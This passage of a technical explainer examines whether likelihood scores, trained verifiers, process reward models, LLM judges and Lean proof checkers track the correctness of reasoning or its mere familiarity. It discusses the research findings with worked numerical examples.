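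PMI always helped when the options were hidden, but it generally reduced the accuracy of the two strongest models, which did best with the options visible. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend against using it with instruction-trained models. They tested models from 2023 or earlier, but current models are also instruction-trained, so the advice may well still apply.

PMI is also biased against answers that are correct for many questions, because these tend to have a high probability in a neutral context, which PMI penalises.

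### What subtraction can and can't fix

The invented model of arithmetic can illustrate an ideal correction. It gave the wrong sum 5 + 4 = 8 about three times the likelihood of a correct line in modular arithmetic. A suitable baseline would reflect how common each template and pair of numbers is, but give every possible result the same probability. It could learn to do this from sums with scrambled answers, much as Ren and colleagues' baseline learned from corrupted images.

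| Line | Model's likelihood | Baseline's likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 = 9 (right) | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.1 |
| 5 + 4 = 8 (wrong) | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 |
| Modulo 7: 5 + 4 = 2 (right) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 |

The template and operand terms cancel, and the correct modular line now beats the wrong sum by a factor of about 60.

But the baseline gives 5 + 4 = 8 and 5 + 4 = 9 the same likelihood, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. If the model had learned a false rule and gave 8 a probability of 0.9, then 8 would get the ratio of 17.1. The correction can remove the advantage of a common form, but it can't fix the model's error about the sum. It also doesn't help within a minimal pair, where both statements already have the same form.

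A baseline can change the order of the answers if it gives them different probabilities. Suppose a model gives 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.4, while a weaker model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the weaker model's, which is equivalent to subtracting log-probabilities, gives about 0.6 for 8 and 4 for 9, so the correct answer, 9, now ranks first. The weaker model's scores supply the extra information that 8 is a common mistake. But ratios can also strongly favour an answer that both models score as unlikely. If the first model gives 11 a probability of 0.01 and the weaker model gives it 0.001, its ratio is 10, and it ranks above both 8 and 9.

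The experiments mostly fit this account. The corrections worked best where the likelihood contained a strong signal mixed with something irrelevant, as with house numbers, and much less well on CIFAR-100 and BoolQ. The experiments also show that the result of subtracting familiarity can depend more on the chosen baseline than on the original score.

### Training a likelihood score to track correctness

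*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* goes further by training with information about which answers are right. It starts with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained with GRPO until it stopped improving. A copy of this model, called the inverse model, then learns to write the reasoning trace from the problem and the answer. The inverse model scores a solution by the average log-probability per token of its trace, given the problem and the solution's own answer.

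Bayes' rule shows what this reversal could achieve by itself. For the original model,

log P(trace | problem, answer) = log P(trace | problem) + log P(answer | problem, trace) − log P(answer | problem)

The original model already determines every term on the right, so a perfect inverse of that model would contain no new information. The last term changes the ranking by penalising common answers, much as PMI does. RLPR's baseline similarly measures whether a trace makes an answer more likely, but it uses the reference answer.

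In practice, an inverse model trained only to reproduce traces with correct answers tended to ignore the answer it was given. The paper therefore adds a contrastive term to the loss, for problems where the original model wrote both right and wrong solutions:

contrastive loss = max[0, 1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)]

Here ℓ₊ is the inverse model's average log-probability per token for traces that led to right answers, and ℓ₋ is the same average for traces that led to wrong ones. If these are −0.5 and −0.9, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero when the gap is 1, where tokens in the successful traces are on average about 2.7 times as likely as those in the unsuccessful ones. This comparison is used only in training, and the final score is an ordinary length-normalised log-probability with nothing subtracted.

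The test was to choose one of 32 solutions to a problem. The results cover only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, since the choice makes no difference on the others.

| How the solution was chosen | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Original model's log-probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Shortest trace | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
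| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |

The inverse model did far better than the original model's log-probability on both tasks. On GSM8K, that log-probability was no better than choosing at random. But the inverse model beat a majority vote there by only about five problems out of 472, a difference that could be due to chance.

The inverse model had a clear advantage over voting on problems where most of the solutions were wrong. It chose correctly 92.9% of the time on Countdown, compared with 38.8% for voting, and 38.3% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 19.3%. When most GSM8K solutions were right, however, voting was correct 99.7% of the time and the inverse model 92.7%, which cancelled out nearly all of the gain.

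The difference between the two tasks may come from what the answer contains. A Countdown answer is a complete formula, so the inverse model could learn to check, without examining the reasoning, whether the formula uses the right numbers and reaches the target. A short program could do this check perfectly. A GSM8K answer is a single number, which gives the inverse model much less to check.

The paper does not report selection accuracy without the contrastive term, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from that term and how much from scoring the trace given the answer. The term uses reference answers to show the model which of its own plausible solutions are wrong, which no fixed baseline can do. The inverse model is therefore a trained verifier whose score is a likelihood. Because its labels depend only on the final answer, it learns to track whether the answer is correct rather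 than whether the reasoning is valid.

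## Do trained verifiers, model judges and proof checkers avoid the problem?

Proof checkers avoid the problem almost entirely, because they apply fixed rules that don't depend on how common a text is. Trained verifiers and model judges can still give too much credit to a solution that looks plausible, because they evaluate its text, even though they don't directly score likelihood.

| Kind of verifier | What its verdict responds to | How familiarity could affect it |
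|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | Features that went with "right" labels in its training data | Familiar-looking steps may usually have had "right" labels |
| Model judge | The solution, the grading instructions and the judge's own earlier training | The judge may prefer text like its own, or misread text unlike it |
| Test or proof checker | The output of a program, or the rules of a formal logic | Not at all, once someone has written the test or the formal statement |

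### Training on labelled solutions

A trained verifier is usually a language model adapted to output a number V, its estimate of the probability that a solution is right. Researchers collect solutions to problems with known answers, label each one right (c = 1) or wrong (c = 0), and adjust the model to reduce

loss = −c log V − (1 − c) log(1 − V)

The verifier's loss is also cross-entropy, but the model predicts the label instead of the next token. In the padded response to "7 + 5", nineteen familiar tokens outweighed one wrong number. A verifier that has learned to detect wrong numbers can give that response a low score and a correct solution in odd wording a high one. But the loss doesn't require the verifier to check the arithmetic. If tidy solutions in the training set are usually right, relying on tidiness also reduces the loss.

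Cobbe and colleagues used an early trained verifier to rank complete solutions in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "outcome reward models" for verifiers that score complete solutions and "process reward models" for those that score each step.

Labels based only on the final answer will reward an invalid solution that happens to reach the correct one. This may be rare in mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared models' solutions to MATH500 problems with reference solutions, and the correctness of the answer almost always matched the validity of the reasoning. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which makes a wrong method unlikely to produce the right one. When models instead had to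 choose the better of two responses, correct choices often came with flawed explanations (26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

Chandra and colleagues, however, read 20 solutions with correct answers and found fundamental flaws in six. Their sample was small and came from weaker models, but the difference could also mean that Gemini grades solutions more leniently than they did.

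### Plausible wrong steps

Labelling each step gives a verifier more information about where a solution goes wrong, but correct steps outnumber wrong ones. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one mistake makes a solution wrong even if most of its other steps are correct.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that this imbalance teaches verifiers to accept too much. They compare how often five models correctly accept right steps and reject wrong ones on a benchmark called PRMBench:

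| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

Qwen-PRM-7B therefore accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to verifiers rewarding fluency and local plausibility. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not measure the likelihood of the wrongly accepted steps. The imbalance alone could make a verifier lenient towards every step, familiar or not.

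They also show that accepting wrong solutions does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones. Suppose a model's solutions are right with probability p, and a verifier accepts every right solution but also a proportion a of the wrong ones. If you sample many solutions and pick one that the verifier accepts, the chance that it is right approaches

p / [p + (1 − p)a]

With p at 0.3 and a at 0.2, this is 68%, and sampling more solutions can't raise it. If the verifier instead rejects half of the right solutions but never accepts a wrong one, each sample has a 15% chance of being right and accepted. Ten samples then contain at least one such solution 80% of the time, and 30 samples 99% of the time.

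This result assumes that the verifier outputs only yes or no. Most verifiers give a score, and a lenient one can still rank solutions perfectly. If right steps score 0.95 and wrong ones 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 lets every wrong step through, but the right steps still rank higher. So the acceptance rates in the table don't show how much harm the bias does when a program picks the highest score.

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose trains the verifier on rankings. Each training example has a right and a wrong next step after the same partial solution, and the loss is

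−log σ(score of right step − score of wrong step)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the right step scores 2 and the wrong one 1, the loss is 0.31, and if the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. The two steps share everything that comes before them, much like a minimal pair, so an easy or familiar problem can't give either of them an advantage.

PRM800K provided only about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers raised the number to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. For example, stating the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation counts as wrong. The proportion of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, and choosing among complete solutions also became more accurate. But a later step may be true and even follow from the steps so far, so some of these pairs may teach the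 verifier a new form of familiarity, in which it expects the usual order of a solution.

### Steering a solution step by step

The method in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, from November 2026, uses verifiers while a model is still writing. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with probability

w = (V × Q)^α

Here V is a step verifier's estimate of how likely the step is to be right, and Q is another verifier's estimate of how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. To train Q, the researchers sampled ten continuations of each partial solution and recorded how many reached the right answer. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them, favouring those with a high w. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

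The program uses Q because a step can be correct without achieving anything. The paper gives the example of restating the problem, which involves no mistake and can get a high V. Suppose a restatement has a V of 0.95 and a Q of 0.3, while a useful step has 0.9 and 0.7. Using V alone, the program would be slightly more likely to accept the restatement. With both scores and an exponent of 1, it accepts the useful step 63% of the time and the restatement 28.5% of the time. With an exponent of 5, it is about 53 times as likely to accept the useful step as the restatement.

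The paper illustrates the problem with restatements but doesn't measure how common it is. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model give some indirect evidence:

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Knights and knaves | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6% | 56.0% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Majority vote among 25 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Vote among 25, weighted by V | 80.5% | 67.0% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
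| Beam search using V | 77.4% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Beam search using Q | 80.1% | 64.8% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| Random acceptance using V and Q (exponent 10) | 81.1% | 70.3% | 64.5% | 63.1% |

Always keeping the steps with the highest V gave a lower average than writing a single solution with no verifier. Restatements could be part of the reason. However, the step verifier was trained on data from MATH problems, and V did help on MATH, so the verifier may be less reliable on other subjects. Widening the beam on ScienceQA and olympiad problems eventually made the results worse, as it often did in machine translation. With random acceptance, leaving out Q lowered the result by only about one percentage point.

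The full method beat the best alternative, a beam search using Q followed by a vote, by 2.4 points. It also took about six and a half times as much computation as a majority vote among 25 solutions, mostly because the verifiers are larger than the model that writes them.

Likelihood still has a role here. With an exponent of 1 and perfectly accurate verifiers, the ideal version of the method produces each solution in proportion to

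P(solution) × P(solution is right)

The verifiers remove the wrong solutions but leave the right ones in the same proportions as the model writes them, so a right solution that the model almost never writes is still rare.

### Grading students and grading models

A model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate a solution, usually without special training for the task. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on the work of real high-school students. They took 16 exam responses to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences, and experts graded all 224 with a step-by-step marking scheme. For comparison, language models, most of them small, were prompted to write as students, and the same experts graded 224 of their solutions to the same problems.

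| Judge | Exactly right on student work | Exactly right on model work | Off by two or more points on student work | Off by two or more points on model work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Every judge did worse on the students' work. The marking scheme was clear enough that two people usually agreed. A second person who regraded 50 student responses gave the same score 82% of the time and was never off by two points.

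Mao and colleagues suspect that the students' reasoning is unfamiliar to the judges. To measure this, they gave Qwen3-8B the text before each step of a mistaken passage and recorded the probability of each token in the step appearing as the very next token. They kept the highest probability for each passage, which averaged 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for models' errors. This is not a likelihood, since it ignores all but one token, and it comes from Qwen3-8B instead of the judges. A maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens. But the models' steps were also more predictable when measured by perplexity, which doesn't have that problem, and when measured with two models from other families.

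Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly graded student responses in a standard style, Gemini's score was still off by at least two points for 88.9% of them. The average probability fell to 0.06 instead of rising towards 0.33. The gap may also come from how the handwritten student work was processed, since software transcribed and translated it. The researchers checked the transcriptions and removed bad ones, but the models' solutions were never transcribed or translated at all.

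### Which way does familiarity bend a judgement?

In all four examples published by Mao and colleagues, Gemini scored a student too highly, giving 11 points out of 14 where the expert gave 2, 7 instead of 1, 14 instead of 9, and 10 instead of 5. If judges simply rewarded familiar text, their scores for the students should be too low.

In the first case, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. Gemini identified the mistake but gave credit for later work that used the wrong function. In the third, the student wrote only that the sides were equal "by the Law of Cosines", and Gemini graded the solution as if the missing algebra had been done. This looks a little like completing a template, with the standard solution filling the gaps in the student's. But Gemini identified the key error in two of the four cases, so part of the disagreement is about how many points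 to deduct for an error. Four chosen cases can't show whether the judges are too generous on average.

The evidence that judges prefer familiar text comes mainly from comparisons between two responses. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used conversations in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply.

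Wataoka and colleagues thought GPT-4 might favour text to which it assigned high probability. They couldn't test this on GPT-4 because its probabilities for the replies weren't available, so they used six weaker models. Most favoured the reply with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. The preference was about as strong when another model had written the reply. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave similar results. The tests used open-ended conversations, so they show a preference for familiar text but don't show whether judges accept familiar-looking errors in reasoning.

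Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used multiple-choice questions, which have right answers. Judges chose between an answer in English and one in another language, and most favoured English. For M-Prometheus-14B, the judge analysed in detail, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for only about 9–16% of the variation. The judge also leaned towards English when the two answers were equally predictable, so perplexity doesn't fully explain its preference for a familiar language.

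The closest test on reasoning is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). They asked model judges to read a program and predict whether it would pass a particular test, then compared the predictions with the results of running the program. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass for 38.0% of the tests its own programs failed, but for only 1.9% of those failed by unrelated models' programs.

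This gap exists partly because GPT-5 writes better programs, whose remaining mistakes are harder to see. When the researchers compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

Perplexity explains at most part of this preference. Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by perplexity for the nine judges whose probabilities they could obtain. If low perplexity were the whole cause, judges would treat their own work and others' work alike when both are highly predictable. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was close to equal treatment on following instructions (0.94) and medical advice (1.03), but it was 1.48 on programs. The estimates for less predictable text are too uncertain to be useful.

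A judge could also favour its own programs because a model that misunderstands a problem may write a program for the wrong task and then accept it for the same reason. Using judges from several model families should help. On the instruction-following benchmark, a majority vote among five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### What tests and proof checkers respond to

A program test avoids these problems by running the code and comparing its output with the expected one, so variable names and comment style don't affect the result. But a test only covers the inputs someone chose, so a program can pass every test and still fail on another input.

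*Eidoku* (Miya, 2025) applies a similar structural check to ordinary language. It rejects a reasoning step if no chain of statements connects its terms, if its meaning is unusually far from the context, or if another model classifies it as invalid. On 1,000 artificial problems of the form "A is B, B is C", Eidoku accepted every true conclusion and no false ones, while two simpler checks accepted 47% and 20% of the false conclusions. However, Miya built the false conclusions to have no connecting chain, which is what Eidoku checks for, and the simpler checks used similarity of meaning and related scores, not raw likelihood. The result shows that Eidoku works on the error it targets, but not that it works on real solutions, where extracting the chain from the text is much harder.

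A proof checker works on a proof already written in a formal language, so it doesn't have to extract anything. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is a widely used example. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as a series of instructions. Lean turns the instructions into individual inferences, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each one against fixed rules. If any inference breaks a rule, Lean rejects the proof.

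Whether the proof checker Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how often anyone has written a similar line. Lean accepts a proof that 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7 but would reject any proof that 5 + 4 = 8 in ordinary arithmetic, even though the invented model of arithmetic gave the wrong sum the higher likelihood. Changing every variable name in a proof to a random word would greatly lower its likelihood, but Lean would still accept it.

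A proof checker such as Lean lets people trust a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. In 1991, the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the conjecture in every dimension in October 2026. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Yang Liang (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day.

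### Likelihood as a source of ideas

A checker can't find a proof by itself, so something has to propose one. A language model does this by writing text that it considers likely, and here a mistaken preference for familiar text costs time instead of producing false results. If each attempt has a probability p of being a valid proof, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

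1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that one attempt produces a valid proof, is 0.01, then 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. If p is 0.0001, reaching the same chance takes about 30,000 attempts. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, a proof checker is a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution, so more sampling keeps helping. A valid proof in an unusual style may take much longer to appear, but the checker won't accept a familiar invalid proof in its place.

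Checking each step separately can save even more work. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, and the model proposes the right one 20% of the time. It would write the whole proof correctly in about one attempt in 10²¹. If the program could recognise and keep each right step, the model would need only about 150 proposals on average.

Lean can immediately reject a step that breaks the rules, but it accepts a legal step that doesn't help finish the proof, just as a step verifier may accept a restatement. A search therefore also needs an estimate of which partial proofs are promising, which Q provides in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. The search can use likelihood as a rough estimate by trying the steps that usually come next in similar proofs.

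The proposals can be original. According to Yang, the key to the local smoothing proof was a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI's models wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language as well as in Lean, so they did more than search through small formal steps.

### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean checks only what someone has formalised in it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results on 6 October 2026, many with Lean versions. But *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of that collection, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." In December, OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional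 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such space. The accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

A theorem's formal statement in Lean may differ from what people meant. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose Olivia has $10 and spends $15 on bagels. If someone formalises this with natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that she has $0 left, although she is $5 in debt. A theorem can also become trivial if its conditions contradict each other. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both below 2 and above 2 is true, because there are no such numbers.

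Lean can't detect these mismatches, because the intended meaning exists only in ordinary language. Someone has to compare the formal statement with that meaning, but this is far less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists the formal statement of each main result and the axioms it uses, so a reader can check 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

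That reader may be a person or a model judge, and either could miss a wrong condition in a statement that otherwise looks standard. Familiarity can therefore still affect whether people accept the result as an answer to the original question.
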